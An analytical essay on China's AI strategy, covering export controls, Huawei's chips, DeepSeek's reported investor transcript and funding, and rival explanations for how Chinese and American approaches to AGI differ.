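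China's cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI+" policy in August 2025. The policy sets targets for adoption rather than spending, with AI agents and AI-equipped devices expected to reach more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. Xi Jinping hopes that combining AI with manufacturing will help make China a "modernised socialist state" by 2035, according to Chatham House.

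The plan also gives the central government control over where data centres are built. Osaji (2026) explains in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that local governments had been building them without a realistic idea of demand or the available electricity. Beijing is also linking data centres into a national network so that companies can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. The government has encouraged open sharing since 2017, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They are also cheap. Osaji puts the price of Kimi K2.6, China's best model until July 2026, at about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with about $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models may not stay open. Asia Society's *Reporting Back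 from WAIC 2026* notes that Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to close their models, even as news reports said Beijing was considering export limits on the most advanced ones.

The European Commission announced its €20 billion gigafactory fund in February 2025. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and by June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. The four American companies spend as much as the whole fund in less than two weeks. The European plan makes more sense as insurance against losing access to American computers than as an attempt to outspend those companies.

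Since 2024, Japan has paid for domestic model developers' computing time through a programme called GENIAC. The trade ministry's draft budget for fiscal 2026 set aside ¥387 billion for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and "physical AI", meaning AI for robots and machines. That is seven times the cost of the eleven-year Fifth Generation project, but this time Japan is backing the same basic kind of model as everyone else.

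The United Arab Emirates has money and energy but no advanced chip industry, so its bet on AI depends on American permission to buy chips. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42. At roughly 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these would use less than 2% of the campus's planned power.

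### The chip shortage and where it came from

The US export controls of October 2022 covered Nvidia's best AI chips and the machines needed to make similar chips. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, and a year later the US government restricted those too. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful chip but a generation older than Nvidia's best. Beijing then limited H200 imports to protect China's own chip makers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, so part of China's chip shortage is now the result of its own policy.

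American beliefs about AI helped to create this constraint. Brookings published a defence of the H200 decision, arguing that the critics' fears made sense only if superintelligence was close. That argument is sound within its limits, but the defence also relied on evidence that AI progress had levelled off, which the advances of 2026 have contradicted. Companies also encouraged the fears. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI warned officials about China while winning contracts from the Pentagon, whose requested AI budget more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

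China's main substitute comes from Huawei, whose best AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. Chinese engineers told the Asia Society's visitors that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". The H100 is an Nvidia chip announced in 2022. Epoch AI compares Huawei and Nvidia by combining how well each chip performs with how many each company makes. Both numbers matter because a laboratory can make up for slow chips by using more of them, but only if enough are made.

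The Chinese government wants more computing power. The *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* lists 22 computing technologies that the ministry hoped to advance by 2026, chiefly for training and running AI models, and invites companies to apply for subsidies. In April 2025 Xi called for a national effort to achieve "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*.

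### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

DeepSeek is a useful test because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have explained his reasoning at length. On 20 May 2026 he spoke to investors for about four hours, and in July a transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript and Bloomberg could not verify it, though Bloomberg's sources said the online reports of his comments frustrated Liang (Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The published versions are edited and translated, so their main arguments are more reliable than their exact figures.

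Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that it came before profit. He had no doubt that bigger models would be more capable. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "What stops our Scaling is actually compute." He said DeepSeek based the size of its models on the chips it had, not on a view of how large a model ought to be. He thought scaling might be reaching its limit in Silicon Valley, but that Chinese companies had never got that far.

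He gave several estimates of China's lag, from six months to two years, and said that DeepSeek had achieved this with a twentieth of America's compute. A rough calculation shows whether a shortage of compute could account for the whole lag. Dario Amodei estimated that the AI industry's computing capacity was tripling each year. If American laboratories' compute grew at that rate, two years earlier they had 1/9 of what they have now. To match their models of that time with 1/20, DeepSeek's methods would have to be

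20 / 9 ≈ 2.2

times as efficient as theirs were then. For a lag of one year the figure is 20/3, or about 6.7. The first figure is easy to believe, given how quickly AI methods improve, and the second is harder. A two-year lag is therefore about what a shortage of compute would produce, but if DeepSeek was only a year behind, its methods must have been unusually good or it must have had other help.

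Liang said Chinese companies had learned to economise because they had to. In a July 2024 interview, he had estimated that China's best laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed half of that gap to weaker model designs and training, and half to less efficient use of data. By 2026 he considered efficiency a Chinese strength. With multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's improvements, one part of a model needed only 5% to 13% of the usual memory, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translated the interview.

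Distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models, may also have helped. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Brookings considers distillation probably only part of the explanation, since the Chinese companies have also published real innovations.

Liang went too far when he said that every difference between Chinese and American AI came from compute. He contradicted himself later in the meeting, when investors asked about high-quality labelled data, which people prepare to teach a model to do a task well. In the version published by The Low Down, he said about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He first blamed a lack of capital for the gap with America, then said the real bottleneck was time, because American companies had started earlier and neither money nor chips could speed up the work.

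### From the founder's money to outside investors

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and paid for all of DeepSeek's early work. In the 2024 interview, Liang said he had no short-term plans to raise capital, because money had never been the problem and the bans on advanced chips were.

In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside financing, which Sinocism (2026) puts at more than ¥50 billion, or about $7.4 billion. Liang put in ¥20 billion himself. Tencent invested ¥10 billion, the battery maker CATL ¥5 billion, and a state AI fund ¥1 billion. The investors valued the company at ¥367.5 billion before the new money came in, so everyone except Liang received only about 7% of it for their ¥30 billion and gained little power to change his plans.

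Liang's need for outside money doesn't mean he was wrong in 2024. Money is of little use to an AI company until a supplier such as Huawei has chips to sell it. Even in 2026, chips seem to have been harder to find than money. Liang told investors that if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion that year (presumably yuan, so about $3 billion), its purchasing department would have done "an awesome job".

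Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports the CEO's estimate that a model at the largest current scale would need about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, which are much weaker than GB300s. At roughly $50,000 each, including the rest of the machine, 50,000 GB300s would cost about $2.5 billion. That is a third of what DeepSeek had just raised, so it could have afforded them if it had been allowed to buy them.

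Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, 8% of the number Liang thought he needed, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He reportedly said bigger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also reportedly said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. He expected Huawei's production to remain too small for about three years, but probably not for five.

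DeepSeek was soon trying to raise at least ¥10 billion more. Fan and Li's sources said that it suspended those talks in July, partly because of the leak, and might resume them later.

### AI as one useful technology among many

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the difference between Chinese and American AI strategy to what each country's leaders believe. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, which is why China's main policy is AI *plus* manufacturing and AI *plus* science. The United States has always judged AI progress against AGI. When a model solves a famous mathematical problem, Americans immediately ask whether AGI is close, while Chinese leaders don't interpret the result in those terms.

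If Sheehan is right, the two sides react differently to the same news, just as two laboratories with different priors reacted differently to GPT-3. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, suggested a possible origin for this difference when he told Thompson that people building AI in the West were shaped by the science fiction they read in their youth, such as Iain M. Banks's novels about a society run by benevolent machines. Schneider called this a hot take, and it is hard to test because many people who read those books went on to work in other fields.

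Ren Zhengfei, who founded Huawei, holds the view that Sheehan describes. Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei's Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute* reports his comparison with nuclear fusion, which he expects to work one day but doesn't consider a reason to stop building power stations now. At the same meeting, in November 2025, he predicted that the world would have too much computing power rather than too little, according to Caixin Global (2025). Six months later Liang complained that Huawei couldn't make enough chips. The two statements are compatible because Ren was talking about the longer term and Liang about the next few years, but only Liang was acting as if more compute would change what his company could do.

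In *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects America's AI bubble to burst. Anyone who believes that has good reason to build less, even with plenty of chips.

Sheehan's account fits governments better than companies. Several Chinese laboratories openly say they want AGI, and in the United States, Amazon and Google publicly justify their spending on grounds that don't depend on AGI.

### Robots for a country with factories

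A third explanation, which Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues for in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, is that each country imagines the AI that its own strengths favour. American laboratories have plenty of chips and expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code for better AI with little need for the physical world. Chinese researchers have fewer chips but a strong robotics industry, and tend to think human-level intelligence needs a body.

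Qian describes the Chinese idea as a loop. A company starts with a model that handles images and sound as well as text. It adds a world model, which predicts the results of an action, and puts both into a robot. The robot acts, its sensors record what happens, and the company retrains the model on those recordings. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, argues that such a loop is necessary because a fixed dataset contains only what people have already expressed.

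Chinese companies and local governments are already building parts of the loop. Alibaba and Ant Group have released models meant to control robots, and some local governments pay for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. The Five-Year Plan lists embodied AI (AI with a physical body) as one of the fields to develop while exploring paths to AGI.

The theory explains where the beliefs came from, as Fey and Ramsay demanded of any account based on different priors. But the idea that intelligence needs a body is much older than the chip shortage. By Qian's own account, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, before China became a manufacturing power. Demis Hassabis also had doubts about learning from text alone, even though he had access to Google's computers.

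China's resources may therefore have determined which existing ideas received money and attention, rather than creating those ideas. Qian takes a similar position in her essay, which describes the chip shortage, the government's interest in practical uses and sincere scientific belief as developing together. Separating them would require evidence that Chinese researchers changed their minds after October 2022, but the essay's examples mostly come from 2025 and 2026.

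DeepSeek is the hardest case for Qian's theory. It has the same chip shortage and access to Chinese factories as other Chinese laboratories, but Liang told investors that world models were irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence. He expects to build robots last, once AI can do the research for him. His immediate priority is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work as an employee does. His view is much closer to that of American laboratories. Qian acknowledges that DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and that Chinese laboratories have no single agreed path.

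### Signs that the two sides are converging

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He says that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and that other laboratories discuss self-improvement on their earnings calls. In his view, the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can let the Americans solve the hard problems of alignment and security and then use the solutions.

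NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Alibaba now publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence. Companies have reason to talk this way even if they don't mean it, because ambitious goals attract investors. Z.ai's chief executive described his plan for AGI just before the company went public.

Their research is better evidence. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian points out that neither organization described its work as recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searched Chinese documents for that phrase would have missed both announcements.

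By late 2026 researchers were using the phrase openly. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) covers a September report, "The Last AI Built by Humans", by people from leading universities and technology companies. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's next model should first of all help DeepSeek build the following one faster. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

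The Communist Party's leaders have been slower to change. But on 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language about this kind of risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. In February *China Daily* had printed an interview about the danger of superintelligence turning out "super-malevolent", with a note that the views might not be its own.

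The *Qiushi* article is still weak evidence that China has adopted the American view. Some readers take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese term can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article didn't call for slowing AI development. A government worried about superintelligence also won't necessarily race to build it, since the same worry could lead it to seek limits.

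The United States has also moved a little towards China's approach. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models, and Google and OpenAI publish smaller models that anyone can download. Waymo and Tesla have made large bets on self-driving cars. Each country therefore has serious supporters of the other's approach, which makes it harder to attribute either approach to a national way of thinking.

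### What Chinese companies would do with unlimited chips

A shortage can hide differences in belief. In the earlier example of spending on superintelligence, an actor who saw it as an ordinary useful technology wanted to spend 20, and one who gave it a 10% chance of being decisive wanted to spend 238. If both can buy only 20 units of compute, they will make the same choice, and their spending won't show which actor holds which belief unless the limit is removed.

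| Explanation | Prediction if chips were unlimited | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Chinese companies quickly train much larger models, until they run out of money or electricity | Strong for the leading laboratories, which already seek foreign chips |
| Belief | They use most of the new chips to serve customers, and training grows slowly | Fits the government's policies and Ren, but not Liang |
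| Endowment | They put the chips into robots and world models at first, then gradually lose interest in that route | Fits several companies, but not DeepSeek |

The leading laboratories appear to want more compute for training. According to the Asia Society, they still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China. A company content to adapt existing models for factories would have little reason to arrange that access.

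If Chinese companies had unlimited chips, money would soon become the next limit. According to Brookings, Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba has since decided to spend "far, far" more than planned, even though it recorded its first operating loss since 2021 (Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026)). But American cloud companies have many more customers to help pay for new data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 63% of the world cloud market in the second quarter of 2025, and Chinese companies held 8%, according to Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*. With unlimited chips, Chinese companies would probably train much larger models than they do now, but still spend less than the Americans.

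When the United States offered China better chips, the H200s, Beijing chose to protect Huawei and other domestic chip makers rather than let its laboratories buy as many as possible. It accepted slower progress in AI to support an industry that Washington couldn't cut off. That choice made sense for a government that expected a long competition or feared that Washington would change its mind again. A government convinced that AGI was a year or two away, and that reaching it first would be decisive, would probably have taken the chips.

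Constraint therefore explains most of what the leading Chinese laboratories do, while Sheehan's account explains more of what the government does. Qian's argument helps explain why robots are so prominent in Chinese plans, though the shrinking workforce would be reason enough for the government to want them. DeepSeek's choices over the next few years will be a better guide than its founder's speeches. If Huawei's production catches up by about 2031, as Liang expects, DeepSeek will have to decide whether to use the new chips to train a much larger model.
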